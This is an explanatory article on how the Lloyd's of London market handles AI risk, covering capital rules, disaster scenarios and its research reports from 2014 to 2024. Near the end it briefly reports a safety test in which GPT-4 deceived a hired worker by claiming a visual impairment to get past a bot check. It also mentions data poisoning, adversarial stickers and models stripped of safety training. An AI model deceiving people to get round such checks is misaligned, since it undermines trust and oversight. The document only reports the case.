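# Lloyd's of London and AI risk: the market, its emerging-risk research and Futureset

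## How the Lloyd's market works and who in it deals with AI

Lloyd's of London is an insurance market in the City of London, not an insurance company. Businesses go there for cover against large or unusual losses, such as a sunk ship, a failed satellite or a stolen customer database. Dozens of competing insurers sell this cover, and they share rules, licences and a credit rating. The Corporation of Lloyd's runs the market and supervises the insurers but sells no policies. News reports often use "Lloyd's" to mean the Corporation, the insurers or the insurers' trade association, although the three have different powers over AI.

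The market grew out of Edward Lloyd's coffee house, where merchants and shipowners met in the late seventeenth century to insure voyages. An Act of Parliament gave it a legal footing in 1871. After a decade of scandals, another Act in 1982 created the Council that governs it today.

Lloyd's' *2026 Strategy* (2026) puts the market's 2025 premium, the price customers paid for cover, at £57.9bn, or about 3% of the world's property and casualty insurance. It puts the capital behind the market at £49.5bn. For the first half of 2026, Lloyd's (2026) reported premium of £34.7bn, 6.9% more than a year earlier, and a pre-tax profit of £3.5bn, down from £4.2bn as investment returns weakened. The combined ratio, which divides claims and expenses by earned premium, was 90.8%, so underwriting was profitable. Capital fell from £49.8bn to £48.4bn over the six months, on a measure that includes about £0.3bn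 of subordinated debt that the £49.5bn figure appears to leave out. Premium grew because the market sold more cover, even though prices fell by 6.7%. Lower prices leave insurers less margin for losses they did not foresee.

### One risk, from client to policy

Suppose a software firm sells hospitals a scheduling tool built on a language model. The hospitals may sue if the tool sends patients to the wrong clinic and someone is harmed, so the firm wants £10m of liability cover. It hires a broker, an intermediary who knows which insurers take such risks. The broker writes up the case and brings it to an underwriter, who decides whether to accept a risk and at what price. She works for a syndicate, one of the competing insurers in the market. If she accepts, she becomes the lead underwriter, who sets the premium, negotiates the wording and takes a share of the risk, say 20%. The broker then takes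 her terms to other syndicates, the followers, which generally accept them and add their own shares until the total reaches 100%.

Suppose that four followers take 15% each and two take 10% each, that the premium is £200,000, and that the hospitals later win £4m. The lead syndicate receives £40,000 of the premium, before the broker's commission, and pays £800,000 of the claim. Each 15% follower pays £600,000 and each 10% follower pays £400,000. Each is liable only for its own share, so if a follower ran out of money, the lead would owe nothing extra.

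This round of visits costs too much for a start-up that wants a small policy. A syndicate can therefore sign a contract, called a binding authority, with a coverholder, an outside firm that issues policies on the syndicate's behalf. The contract sets which clients the coverholder may accept, the largest limit it may offer, and the prices and wordings it may use. The start-up deals only with the coverholder, but the syndicate pays any claim. The arrangement is attractive for a risk as new as AI because a specialist coverholder may know how to test a model when the syndicate does not, but it also puts the syndicate one step further from the risks it insures.

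### Who can decide what

Members supply the capital at Lloyd's. Most are companies, but some are private individuals, whom the market still calls Names. One or more members form a syndicate. A company called a managing agent runs the syndicate, employs its underwriters and is responsible for their conduct. A headline that "Lloyd's" has insured an AI product therefore means that an underwriter at a managing agent has committed members' capital to cover it.

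The Council makes the market's rules and controls its central funds. The Corporation oversees the market day to day under the Council's authority. It also hosts the Lloyd's Lab, a programme for insurance start-ups, and pays for research, which it has done since 2021 through a platform called Futureset.

The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), the managing agents' trade association, is separate from both. It keeps a large library of model clauses that underwriters can put into their policies. It also does its own research on AI. Its *AI adoption more than doubles across the Lloyd's market in 12 months* draws on 39 survey responses, from firms with over 60% of the market's underwriting capacity, and on 11 interviews.

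| Decision | Who takes it | What constrains or informs it |
|---|---|---|
| Price a risk | The managing agent's underwriter, or a coverholder within its contract | The syndicate's approved business plan |
| Set a policy wording | The underwriter, in negotiation with the broker | LMA model clauses; a market-wide requirement for a cyber clause in nearly all classes |
| Approve a syndicate's business plan | The Corporation | The managing agent drafts the plan |
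| Order a stress test | The Corporation, for syndicates and the market | The state regulator can order its own |
| Commission research | The Corporation, the LMA or any firm | The findings bind nobody |

The market's state regulator is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers' finances. Its latest exercise was the 2026 Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test. The Corporation welcomed the results in November in *PRA's Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test highlights the resilience* (2026).

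### Three layers of capital

Three layers of money back every policy, and the market calls them its chain of security. Lloyd's *Capital structure* gives the size of each layer at the end of 2025.

Syndicates pay claims first from their premium trust funds, which totalled £95.3bn. Managing agents hold all premiums in these trusts, and a syndicate cannot release profit until it has provided for all its liabilities. The second layer is the Funds at Lloyd's, £31.1bn that members have deposited to support their own underwriting. The Corporation holds each deposit in trust and cannot use it to pay another member's claims. The third layer is the central assets, chiefly the £3.2bn Central Fund, along with £3.0bn that the Corporation can call from members, £0.4bn of its own assets and £0.3bn of subordinated debt. The Council may use central assets to pay a valid claim that a member cannot meet, but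 it is not obliged to, so policyholders have no right to the money.

The layers together hold about £133bn. This is much more than the market's £49.5bn of capital because insurers expect to pay out most of the trust-fund money in claims.

A formula sets how much members must deposit. The managing agent first calculates the syndicate's Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR), the sum that would cover its losses with 99.5% confidence, or in 199 of every 200 outcomes its model produces. The European rules known as Solvency II look twelve months ahead. Lloyd's makes syndicates carry the calculation on until they have paid every liability, a stricter demand for liability insurance, where lawsuits can arrive years after the error. The Corporation reviews the result and adds 35%:

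Economic Capital Assessment (ECA) = 1.35 × SCR

A syndicate with an SCR of £100m thus needs £135m. A member with a fifth of that syndicate would account for £27m.

All of this depends on the model of losses. Hurricane models draw on a long record of storms, but AI liability has no comparable record, so its contribution to the 99.5% figure must rest largely on judgement. Speaking in May about cyber insurance, a neighbouring class, the Corporation's chief of market performance, Rachel Turk, told the market that catastrophe assumptions are "widely open to interpretation" where insurers have no past catastrophes to learn from (Wells, 2026, *Lloyd's warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors*). She described the margin in cyber prices as "marginal" and weakening rapidly, even without accounting for AI.

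### Accumulation and the Realistic Disaster Scenarios

Insurers call it accumulation when one cause would make many policies pay out, possibly policies of different kinds. AI is prone to this because thousands of businesses may build on the same few models. A single fault could lead to claims on a hospital's liability policy, a law firm's professional indemnity policy and a factory's property policy in the same week.

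A hypothetical example shows why the Corporation worries about this more than any one syndicate does. Ten syndicates each have £135m of members' funds. Each expects to lose at most £60m if a widely used model fails, because it has counted only its policies for AI companies and not the ordinary policies of clients who use the model. When the model fails, each loses £160m beyond the premiums it holds. If the members cannot add to their deposits, each syndicate is £25m short, and the Central Fund faces a bill of £250m, which is about 8% of its value, compared with about 0.8% if only one syndicate had fallen short.

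No managing agent could have foreseen this from its own records, because it cannot see its competitors' books. It also has little reason to try. It has a strong motive to protect its own members' £135m, but losses beyond that sum fall on a fund that the whole market pays into. The Corporation sees all the books and looks after the fund.

Its main instrument is a set of mandatory stress tests, the Realistic Disaster Scenarios. The Corporation describes an event, and managing agents estimate what it would cost each syndicate. Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* lists eleven compulsory headings for 2026: nine natural catastrophes, from Florida windstorm to UK flood, plus terrorism and cyber. For these, the Corporation also adds up the losses of all syndicates. Six specialist scenarios, including liability, require a report only if the estimated loss passes a threshold. Each syndicate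 must also devise two scenarios of its own for material losses that the other scenarios miss.

Lloyd's guidance for the 2026 planning round limits a syndicate's estimated loss from a scenario. The loss may not exceed 80% of the sum of the syndicate's ECA and planned profit before reinsurance (the cover that insurers buy for themselves) is taken into account, or 30% of that sum afterwards. With an ECA of £135m and a planned profit of £15m, the limits are £120m and £45m. A syndicate over these limits has to write less of the business in question or buy more reinsurance.

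AI has no heading of its own on the 2026 list. Cyber scenarios may cover part of the exposure, and in May Turk said the Corporation was replacing one of them, probably by the fourth quarter. A managing agent that fears the failure of a shared AI model can also make it one of the syndicate's two self-devised scenarios. The 80% and 30% ceilings apply to self-devised scenarios for syndicates on the Corporation's standard model, but not for those that calculate capital with their own internal models, which leaves a gap. For 2027 Lloyd's has started to require a written description of each self-devised scenario, which should at least show the Corporation how many firms have chosen AI. The same planning round uses new data on non-natural catastrophes so the Corporation can judge their importance by risk and not by premium alone.

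### Silent AI and the limits of the Corporation's power

The ten syndicates in the example lost money on policies that nobody had thought of as AI insurance. Insurers call this exposure silent AI, meaning AI-related loss that a policy neither expressly covers nor expressly excludes. For example, a professional indemnity policy may cover negligent advice without mentioning advice drafted by a chatbot. If the policyholder is liable for that advice, the insurer may well have to pay, even though the underwriter didn't account for the chatbot when setting the premium.

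How far policies are silent on AI depends on how one reads their existing clauses. In the Lloyd's Market Association's *Understanding artificial intelligence risk in insurance products* (2025), the association's head of technical underwriting treats AI as software and therefore as a subset of cyber risk. Most LMA cyber clauses define "computer system" to include software, so on this view they already apply to AI. The article gives the example of a program that controls the chemicals in drinking water. If the program poisons customers, a negligent water company is likely to be liable whether or not the program used AI, and it is not obvious why its insurance should treat the two cases differently.

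The argument is sound on liability, but it does not settle whether the price was right. The article acknowledges that some AI systems change as they operate and may respond differently to the same input at different times, and that the LMA may need separate AI definitions if the technology alters the risk. It also notes that the contaminated water could trigger both injury claims against the company and claims on the victims' own accident and health policies, a small example of accumulation.

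Policies in nearly all classes of business must include a cyber clause, which may affirm cover, cap it at a lower limit or exclude the loss. If two factories had the same faulty AI controller, one could be covered and the other not, because of clauses that neither underwriter chose with AI in mind.

The Corporation could try to impose one answer but has decided against it. In May 2026 Insurance Times quoted Turk as saying, about unclear cyber wordings, that the Corporation was "not seeking to become prescriptive" and would "lean heavily on the LMA". According to Wells, she acknowledged a mixed record of dictating wordings and urged the market to regulate itself. The strategy Lloyd's published in March 2026, which aims among other things to make oversight cheaper and more predictable, lists the Corporation's own "historical tendency to dictate rather than enable the market" among the market's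 problems. In November Lloyd's (2026) announced a simpler operating model that it said would preserve its standards of oversight, and Kehnscherper (2026), in *Lloyd's of London Forms New Oversight Arm in Efficiency Push*, reported that the change included a new oversight arm.

Even a more forceful Corporation could not order the market to insure AI. It can reject a business plan that contains too much AI liability, question the capital behind it or demand an estimate of the worst case. But the managing agents decide whether to accept a risk, and they commit their members' money, not the Corporation's. If every underwriter who sees the hospital software firm's proposal finds it too uncertain to price, the firm goes without cover at Lloyd's. The Corporation can make the risk easier to price by paying for research that no single syndicate would fund.

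## The Emerging Risk Reports and the first studies of AI, to 2020

The Corporation took up this kind of research after losses the market had failed to foresee, the worst of which came from asbestos. Insurers had covered employers and manufacturers for decades without charging for asbestos disease, and when workers fell ill many years later, the claims came in under those old policies. Trevor Maynard led the Corporation's work on new risks, first as manager of emerging risks in 2006 and later as head of innovation in 2019. In *Good Practice for Managing Emerging Risks* (2014), he put the cost of asbestos to the insurance industry at $150bn, about a third of it legal fees. In *Emerging Risks management at Lloyd's* (2011), he listed asbestos with the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, the Exxon Valdez spill and Hurricanes Hugo and Andrew among the losses of the 1980s and 1990s.

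Maynard dated the emerging risks team to 2007, but the Corporation was already publishing reports before then, including one covered in Claims Journal's *Lloyd's Releases Second '360 Report' on Climate Change* (2006). In May 2007 the Corporation also set up a quarterly meeting where underwriters, analysts and modellers could suggest topics and discuss the team's findings. Lloyd's' *Emerging risks special interests group* describes the meeting as a bridge to the market. Early subjects included nanotechnology, pandemics and hormone replacement therapy.

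The team defined an emerging risk as an issue that looks significant but that insurers may not fully understand or allow for in their policy terms, prices, reserves or capital. Silent AI fits this definition well. Maynard listed the stages of the work as "research; report; discuss; lobby; scenario; model", so a published report was meant to lead to scenarios and models that insurers could use in their calculations. For example, *Identification & Management of Emerging Risks* (Beecroft, 2015) recounts that the Corporation commissioned research on solar storms and the North American grid. The researchers expected an extreme storm about once in 150 years, and estimated that a severe one could leave 20 to 40 million people without power for 16 days to two years. By 2014, according to Maynard, the Corporation's scenarios included space weather.

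Corporation staff wrote some of the reports and universities wrote or co-wrote others, often with underwriters from the market as reviewers. The main stated purpose was to inform underwriters, but the reports also promoted the market. At the launch of a 2015 study of cyber attack, Lloyd's (2015) recommended cyber insurance to businesses and asked governments to share data. By 2019 the search for new business was more prominent, and the innovation team ran the work. The reports of 2014, 2015 and 2019 discussed below all carry a disclaimer that they offer general information, not advice, and that Lloyd's accepts no liability to anyone who relies on them.

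### From a blackout to an insured loss

The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, a research group at the University of Cambridge's Judge Business School, writes stress-test scenarios, which describe in detail an extreme but plausible event and its costs. One of its first cyber risk scenarios concerned a "logic bomb", malicious code that stays hidden in software until something triggers it. *Understanding Cyber Risk* (Ruffle, 2015) called the scenario a first exploration of how losses might coincide in a cyber catastrophe. The Centre later wrote a report on marine risk with the Corporation, and after 2021 it produced seven systemic risk scenarios for Futureset. Its best-known early work for the market is *Business Blackout* (Lloyd's, 2015), on an attack on the US power grid.

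The study begins with a fictional attack in which hackers plant a program called Erebos in power station control rooms in the north-eastern United States. It lies dormant for months, then one day in July burns out 50 generators, about 7% of the region's large ones. Across 15 states and Washington DC, 93 million people lose power. Half the area has electricity again within three days and 90% within two weeks. In the most extreme of the three versions of the scenario, 100 generators fail and it takes four weeks to restore power to 90% of the area.

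The Cambridge team then converted the outage into an economic shock. In the mildest version, the average place in the region loses 3.78 days of power. The region holds 29.5% of the US population, and the team assumed that consumption and labour productivity would halve wherever the power was off. Spread over a quarter of 91 days, the shock to the national economy is:

0.295 × (3.78 ÷ 91) × 0.5 ≈ 0.61%

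The team entered this figure, with further shocks to exports and confidence, into a model of the US economy from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics. In the model, output over five years was $243bn lower in the mildest version, and $1,024bn lower in the extreme version, than it would have been without the attack. The direct cost of the interruption in the mildest version was only $60.9bn. Most of the damage was indirect, for example from firms being unable to get supplies.

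Insurers would pay for only a small part of this. For each kind of policy, the team estimated how many customers would suffer a loss, how many had the right cover, and how large the average claim would be. For event cancellation, the simplest case, about 25 large insured events at $2.5m each come to $63m. The full estimate has six groups of claimants.

| Claimants | Mildest version ($bn) | Most extreme version ($bn) |
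|---|---|---|
| Power generation companies | 4.46 | 13.05 |
| Suppliers that those companies sue | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| Businesses that lose power | 10.48 | 38.83 |
| Businesses elsewhere that depend on them | 3.68 | 15.31 |
| Homeowners | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Organisers of cancelled events | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Total | 21.40 | 71.11 |

Homeowners claim the same amount in both versions because most of their loss is frozen food, which spoils within about a day. Everyone else's claims depend heavily on how long the outage lasts.

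The largest single item in the mildest version, $6.8bn, depends on a legal judgement. Many large businesses have an extension to their property insurance that pays if a supplier such as a power company fails, but only if the cause is fire, lightning, explosion or an aircraft impact. The team assumed that burnt-out generators would count as fire damage, and that insurers could refuse claims where the policy had a particular cyber exclusion. If insurers lost the disputes that the team assumed they would win, their total bill would rise by at least $5.5bn, or about a quarter. The team deliberately included fire and explosion in the scenario to make the claims more credible, which is reasonable in a stress test but means the total partly reflects how the team wrote the event.

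The probability was even less certain, because there was no history of such attacks to test it against. Lloyd's thought this class of event was well within the one-in-200 standard that insurers must be able to survive. Beecroft, who managed the emerging risks team, wrote that insurers had to accept expert judgement on the probability of emerging risks. The study did not divide the losses between insurers and their reinsurers, but it came with a guide that a company could use to work out its own share.

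Despite these weaknesses, the exercise usefully warned underwriters of two problems that would return with AI. One attack might increase claims in 32 lines of insurance, and there was "silent" cyber exposure in policies whose writers had never considered hacking.

### Driverless cars and the 2016 claim

AI first entered the series as a vehicle technology. Yeomans (2014), in *Autonomous vehicles*, described driverless cars and drones as applications of increasingly sophisticated AI and robotics. She set out five levels of autonomy, from full human control to a car that could drive with no one inside, which she noted did not yet exist. Her main insurance question was who would pay after a crash. In the UK the car's user was liable first, and the user's insurer could then pursue the manufacturer if the technology was defective. Yeomans thought this might have to change once the law let people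 stop watching the road. She also expected human error to remain a risk, since drivers would have to supervise the system and take back control.

The evidence does not support a later claim that Lloyd's developed the first autonomous vehicle insurance in 2016. In June 2016, Adrian Flux launched what Wired-Gov's *Driverless Car Insurance Becomes a Reality* (2016) called the UK's first driverless car policy, which covered damage from hacking and accidents caused by automated features. Insurance Age's *Adrian Flux claims first with launch of driverless car policy* identifies the firm as a broker, so an insurer presumably carried the risk. A Lloyd's syndicate could have been involved, but there is no good evidence that one was.

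Three years later, Lloyd's chief executive, John Neal, was still talking to carmakers about how to set up new kinds of policy, according to Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's of London Aims to Revamp Auto Coverage* (2019). The market has a stronger claim to having insured Europe's first on-road autonomous journey with nobody in the vehicle, in 2022. *The Future of Autonomy*, published by Lloyd's, credits this to the syndicate Apollo ibott 1971, working with the broker Marsh and the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa Europe.

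### "Taking control": AI and robots in 2019

In April 2019 the Corporation launched two reports under the title "Taking control", its first devoted to AI and robots. It produced the first, *Taking control: Artificial intelligence and insurance* (2019), with the University of Surrey. Roger Maull, John Collomosse and Steve Brewer worked on it with Lloyd's staff, reviewing the literature and consulting academics, technologists, economists and insurers. Unlike the Cambridge team, they did not construct a scenario or estimate a loss.

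The AI described in the studies mostly did one job at a time, such as reading eye scans, spotting card fraud or picking groceries in a warehouse. The studies distinguished automated systems, which follow pre-programmed instructions, from autonomous ones, which act independently towards a programmed goal. They attributed most of the new risk to the move from automated to autonomous systems.

Lloyd's press release *Artificial intelligence and robots create new risks and opportunities* (2019) lists four areas of risk: trust and transparency, ethics, security and safety. The report itself gives liability as the fourth area instead, and covers safety mainly when discussing defective products and attacks on safety-critical systems.

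The team was concerned about trust and transparency because nobody could fully explain how a deep neural network, a program that learns its own rules from examples, reached a decision. Developers could measure its accuracy on test data, but no test set could contain every situation that a driverless car would meet. The team's discussion of ethics concentrated on bias. Amazon had tested a recruitment tool trained on ten years of applications, many of them from men, and the tool learned to favour male candidates. On security, the team described how attackers could corrupt the data a model learned from, or place a sticker in a scene so that a vision system failed to recognise an object. They expected breaches of interconnected AI systems to have systemic economic effects.

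Liability received the most attention among the insurance issues. A manufacturer is generally liable for a defect that harms a user. Maull and his colleagues doubted that this rule fitted a system whose decisions came from its own interpretation of the world and not directly from its design. An AI system cannot be liable for negligence, so a court might divide the blame among the product's maker, the AI's supplier and the business that used it. The researchers expected companies to protect themselves with more warranties and indemnities in their contracts. The European Parliament had suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day have legal personality, but the European Commission did not adopt the idea. The UK took a more practical course for self-driving cars in 2018. Under its law, the motor insurer compensates the victim first and then tries to recover the money from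 the manufacturer.

The team considered the classes of insurance in turn. In motor insurance, they thought claims might move from drivers' policies to manufacturers' product liability policies. Product recalls could grow, because a fault in driverless technology might affect several carmakers in several countries. In medical malpractice, an insurer could easily exclude errors that were clearly the AI's, but if a doctor had used AI as an aid, it would be harder to determine what had caused the harm. One badly designed algorithm could also produce many claimants at once. Professional indemnity insurers faced the risk of negligent advice from automated advisers, which could cost a client money even if the software had no defect.

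The worry for cyber insurers was phishing, in which a criminal poses as someone trustworthy to obtain money or passwords. Chatbots could write personalised messages in large numbers and learn which ones worked. Fidelity insurers, who cover fraud by employees, might receive more claims involving staff with access to IT systems, and realistic fake audio and video would make impersonation easier. Political risk insurers might face claims from unrest fed by disinformation or job losses.

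The treatment of advanced AI is brief and not quite consistent. The team placed "strong" AI that could reason beyond human capacity "firmly within the realms of science fiction", yet predicted a longer-term shift to systems indistinguishable from human intelligence. They mentioned warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk about the danger to humanity, and discussed autonomous weapons. But they did not examine how people might lose control of an advanced system, or what that would mean for insurers.

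The companion report, "Robots and risk", dealt with cobots, robots that work alongside people in places such as factories, farms, hospitals and shops. A cobot might injure a co-worker, leak trade secrets or stop a production line after a fault or a cyber attack. Cobots would also generate data that could help insurers set prices. According to Business Insurance's *With AI, insurers confronted with new risk landscape*, Lloyd's thought insurance could speed up the use of cobots by helping customers identify and reduce the risks.

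### What the 2019 analysis foresaw and missed

Much of this has aged well, considering that few businesses used large language models at the time. The passages on personalised phishing and fake video described real problems early. Maull and his colleagues also suggested that companies selling algorithm-based systems might want insurance against wrong outputs, and that an insurer would have to test the algorithm first. Underwriters later began to sell affirmative AI cover, which is close to this idea. Maull and his colleagues also expected advances within five years in training AI on large volumes of data not labelled by hand, for example from the internet, much as language models are trained now.

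The report said that AI performs better the narrower its task, which was a fair summary of the systems known at the time. It did not anticipate that language models would be useful for many tasks, so that a law firm, a hospital and a software company could all come to depend on the same one. It hints several times at the resulting accumulation of risk, including in its discussion of a multi-manufacturer recall and an algorithm that harms many patients. But it treated each class of insurance separately and did not address what one shared fault would cost across all of them.

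*Business Blackout* had addressed that question for a cyber attack four years earlier, so the method was available. The executive summary of the 2019 report gives insurers ten recommendations, mostly about building AI responsibly or using it well in their own companies. Only the tenth is about examining how clients' AI will affect existing policies, and none is about estimating the largest loss that AI could cause. An underwriter could learn from the report which policies to worry about, but not how much money was at stake. The Corporation returned to the subject in 2024 with a report on generative AI.

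## Futureset from 2021 to 2025: the Cambridge scenarios and the generative AI report

The Corporation launched Futureset on 8 February 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its emerging risks group had discussed pandemics years earlier, yet Lloyd's (2021) wrote that COVID-19 had shown gaps in how well people understood and prepared for systemic risks. Lloyd's uses "systemic risk" to mean an unlikely event with a very large impact that strikes many sectors, societies or economies, or one enterprise on which the world depends. John Neal, then chief executive, wanted insurers, governments and customers to plan for such events together.

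Futureset was open to anyone and offered research, events and teaching. It began with six masterclasses on systemic risk, which the Corporation developed with the LMA and the Chartered Insurance Institute, a professional body. At the first, Neal and his guests discussed how governments and insurers could work together against such risks. The programme for 2021 focused on the lessons of COVID-19 and on climate change, and did not mention AI.

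The Futureset team studies a few topics at a time through research, reports and events, often with outside experts. Its main research partner was the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, which had written *Business Blackout*. Tamara Evan, a researcher there, told Lloyd's that academics could do detailed research but struggled to see what it changed, and that Lloyd's could use it to look for solutions. Trevor Maynard, who had led the Corporation's emerging risks work, had moved to the Centre by 2023 as its executive director of systemic risks.

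### Seven scenarios, none about AI

In an early leaflet, *Is your business prepared for these major systemic risks?*, Lloyd's promised a digital tool for early 2022 that would show businesses what systemic risks could cost them. The first scenario came out in October 2023, when Lloyd's (2023) announced a series of nine. A year later Lloyd's planned eight, and in March 2025 Lloyd's (2025) described the solar storm scenario as the seventh and last.

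| Scenario | Published | Global loss over five years, mildest to worst ($trn) | Average loss ($trn) | Expected loss ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather causing food and water shortages | October 2023 | 3.0 to 17.6 | 5.0 | 711 |
| Cyber attack on payment systems | October 2023 | 2.2 to 16.0 | 3.5 | 140 |
| Economic stagnation | January 2024 | 4.6 to 16.9 | 5.2 | 62 |
| Volcanic eruption | May 2024 | 1.3 to 4.8 | 1.6 | 14 |
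| Geopolitical conflict | October 2024 | 7.8 to 50.0 | 14.5 | Not in the announcement |
| Human pandemic | December 2024 | 7.3 to 41.7 | 13.6 | 396 |
| Solar storm | March 2025 | 1.2 to 9.1 | 2.4 | 17 |

None of the seven scenarios was about AI, and neither were any of the ten threats listed in the leaflet (nine if extreme weather and food shortages count as one). Two of the threats, limits on data sharing and a failure of the internet, never became scenarios. Of the ten, an internet failure would have been the most similar to the collapse of a widely used AI service, since both would stop many unrelated businesses at once. Lloyd's did not explain in its announcements why it had shortened the series.

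As in *Business Blackout*, the Cambridge team measured each loss by how far output over five years would fall below a forecast without the event, this time using global gross domestic product (GDP). *Building global resilience against systemic risk*, Lloyd's overview of the series, reports that the scenarios cover 107 countries and 277 cities at three levels of severity: major, severe and extreme.

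The meaning of each level depends on the event. For stagnation, Lloyd's (2024) defined the mildest level as three consecutive quarters of limited growth and the worst as seven, with a stagnant population and unchanging institutions. For a volcano, it used the depth of ash, from 5cm to 2m, and added a volcanic winter at the worst level. Lloyd's (2024) attributed most of the loss in the conflict scenario to wrecked infrastructure and the rerouting of trade, and the loss in the pandemic scenario mainly to lockdowns and travel restrictions.

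The weather scenario's eight regional losses cannot be added together to give a global loss, because each assumes that the disaster centres on a different region. Their sum is $18.9trn, almost four times the global figure of $5trn. The cyber scenario is a single worldwide event, so its eight regional losses add up to $3.4trn, close to the global average of $3.5trn.

### The arithmetic of the cyber scenario

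The cyber scenario is the closest of the seven to AI. Lloyd's *Illuminating cyber crime* describes a hypothetical attack in which criminals tamper with a routine update to software that financial firms use to verify payments. Customers cannot pay for goods, banks cannot clear payments, and lending between banks stops. The attackers also divert money, and firms need months to find and repair all the damage. In the mildest version, important systems stop working. The middle version adds a massive theft of data, and in the most severe, the attack also corrupts transaction records and their backups, so nobody knows which records to trust.

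Lloyd's (2023) gave the three levels probabilities of 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12%. The average loss of $3.5trn, which weights each level by its probability, is the expected global loss if one of the three attacks took place. This average lies near the bottom of the range because the mildest attack accounts for 84% of the total probability. The published figures imply a loss of roughly $9trn for the middle level.

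The expected loss also allows for the likelihood that no attack happens. The three probabilities add up to 3.94%, so:

Expected loss = 0.0394 × $3.5trn ≈ $138bn

This matches the published figure of $140bn, allowing for rounding. The difficulty is the period that the probabilities cover. Lloyd's defined them as the chance of the event in the next five years, but also described 3.32% as "1 in 30-year". An event that happens on average once in 30 years has a chance of about 3.3% in any one year. Its chance over five years is:

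1 − (29/30)⁵ ≈ 16%

The probabilities make more sense as annual figures than as five-year ones. The middle probability, 0.50%, is exactly one in 200, and 0.12% is roughly one in 1,000. Lloyd's glossary also lists "average annual loss" as another name for the expected loss, although it defines probability over five years. If 3.32% were the five-year chance, the attack would happen about once in 150 years.

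A business using the figures would need to know which reading is right. On the annual reading, the chance of at least one of these attacks within five years is about 18%, and the expected loss is $140bn a year. On the five-year reading, the chance is about 4% and the expected loss is $28bn a year. In the weather scenario, the three probabilities add up to 3.69%. Multiplied by an average loss of $5trn, that gives an expected loss of about $185bn, but Lloyd's published $711bn and did not explain the difference in its announcement.

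All of these probabilities are judgements, since no attack of even the mildest kind has happened. The team considered precedents including NotPetya, malicious software that caused about $10bn of damage worldwide in 2017. The mildest scenario would cost the economy more than 200 times as much. In *Counting the economic cost*, Lloyd's acknowledged that the frequency and cost of such an attack were difficult to model, and that its estimates would change as evidence accumulated. It put the loss in the mildest scenario at $2.3trn, slightly above the figure in the announcement, and expected a full recovery by the third year.

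Alexander Martin criticised the scenario in The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*, pointing out that it requires several unprecedented attacks to succeed at the same time against independent systems run by different organisations. The UK government's National Risk Register had rated an attack on even one financial network a remote chance. Martin also noted that the attackers move stolen money through a banking system that can no longer clear payments. Lloyd's itself wrote that most payment firms run their own software and share few components, which makes one fault less likely to disable them all. Businesses that rely on the same AI supplier don't have that protection.

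### Planning aids, not stress tests

Lloyd's stated in a notice attached to the research that the work "does not seek to replace or inform" the Realistic Disaster Scenarios, the Corporation's compulsory stress tests. Futureset's description of the payments attack therefore did not oblige syndicates to estimate their own losses from it, and the $3.5trn figure had no direct effect on the capital that members had to deposit. The headline figures are for lost GDP, most of which no insurer would pay. Customers worldwide spent just over $9bn on cyber insurance in 2022, so the insured part of a multi-trillion-dollar loss would be small.

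Lloyd's defended scenarios as a way to think about risks that are hard to quantify. A company can use them to rehearse its response in a war game, check its contingency plans and find assumptions its managers have never questioned. Lloyd's stressed plausible futures over accurate predictions of single outcomes. This is a good argument for the scenarios' narratives, because a hospital that rehearses two weeks without card payments will learn something whether the odds are one in 30 or one in 150. It is a weaker argument for giving probabilities to two decimal places, especially when readers cannot tell whether they apply to one year or five.

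The series also had a commercial purpose. When Lloyd's announced the cyber scenario, it noted that its market took more than a fifth of the world's cyber premiums and that it wanted this business to grow. Several other announcements listed types of insurance that customers could buy against the disaster described.

### The roundtable of November 2023

While the Cambridge series was under way, the Corporation began to study generative AI separately. On 3 November 2023 it hosted a day of discussion with The World Innovation Network (TWIN) and WTW, an insurance broker and advisory firm. More than 30 experts from universities, banking, insurance and technology attended. The closing panel included the computer scientist Sue Black, Keyun Ruan of Google Cloud and Marco Lo Giudice, the Corporation's head of emerging risks.

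According to the summary by Lloyd's (2023), the panellists discussed biased data, surveillance, manipulation of public opinion and hacking. They thought people should be more involved as the technology became more complex. The most relevant point for insurers was that it would be difficult to trace who was liable when AI caused harm, which the University of Surrey team had explained in more detail in 2019. The panel did not quantify these risks, and the summary carries a notice that it is not the Corporation's own view.

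### Which kind of AI safety?

The Corporation published its own study, *Generative AI*, on 12 March 2024. It covers how criminals and hostile states might use large language models, the programs behind chatbots, in cyber attacks. Unlike the Cambridge scenarios, it does not estimate losses.

The Corporation's analysts first asked why such capable models had caused so little cybercrime, and they credited three barriers. AI companies kept the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, on their own computers. Training and running a large model cost too much for most criminals. Companies also trained their models to refuse harmful requests and monitored what users asked.

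In the analysts' view, these barriers failed in 2023. Someone leaked the weights of Meta's Llama model, and a few months later Meta released the more powerful Llama 2 openly. Other developers made versions without the safety training. By September 2023, a model about as capable as GPT-3.5, which had powered the first ChatGPT, could run offline on a laptop, without any company monitoring its use. The analysts called this "a pivotal breakdown in AI governance".

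They distinguished three meanings of "AI safety". The first concerns autonomy and advanced capabilities, meaning systems powerful enough to threaten public safety or global security. The second concerns what models produce, including biased, false or private material. The third concerns people who use models maliciously. The study covered only the third, although the analysts thought the second was serious and might affect policies other than cyber and technology liability insurance.

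They set the first aside because of "the lack of quantitative or even qualitative information on this topic". An insurer could reasonably say in early 2024 that it had no loss data on autonomous AI, but the claim that even qualitative information was missing went too far, because the study itself contains some. In a footnote, the analysts described a safety test in which GPT-4 hired a freelance worker to help it pass a check designed to keep out bots, and pretended to have a visual impairment. They also warned that AI controlling industrial or financial systems might fail unpredictably without being attacked.

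### Four drivers of cyber threat

The main part of the study considers four factors that make attacks more frequent or severe. For each, the analysts rated the potential impact and the evidence that AI was changing that factor.

| Driver | Evidence | Potential impact |
|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities | High | Very high |
| Planning and carrying out campaigns | High | High |
| Attackers' balance of risk and reward | Low | Low/medium |
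| Single points of failure, in the summary table | Low | Medium/high |
| Single points of failure, in the detailed text | Medium | Very high |

Models can search software for weaknesses much more cheaply than human experts. Defenders can use the same tools, but the analysts expected attackers to gain more at first. Criminal groups can specialise and have a strong financial motive, while company security teams have other duties and often maintain old systems that are hard to fix.

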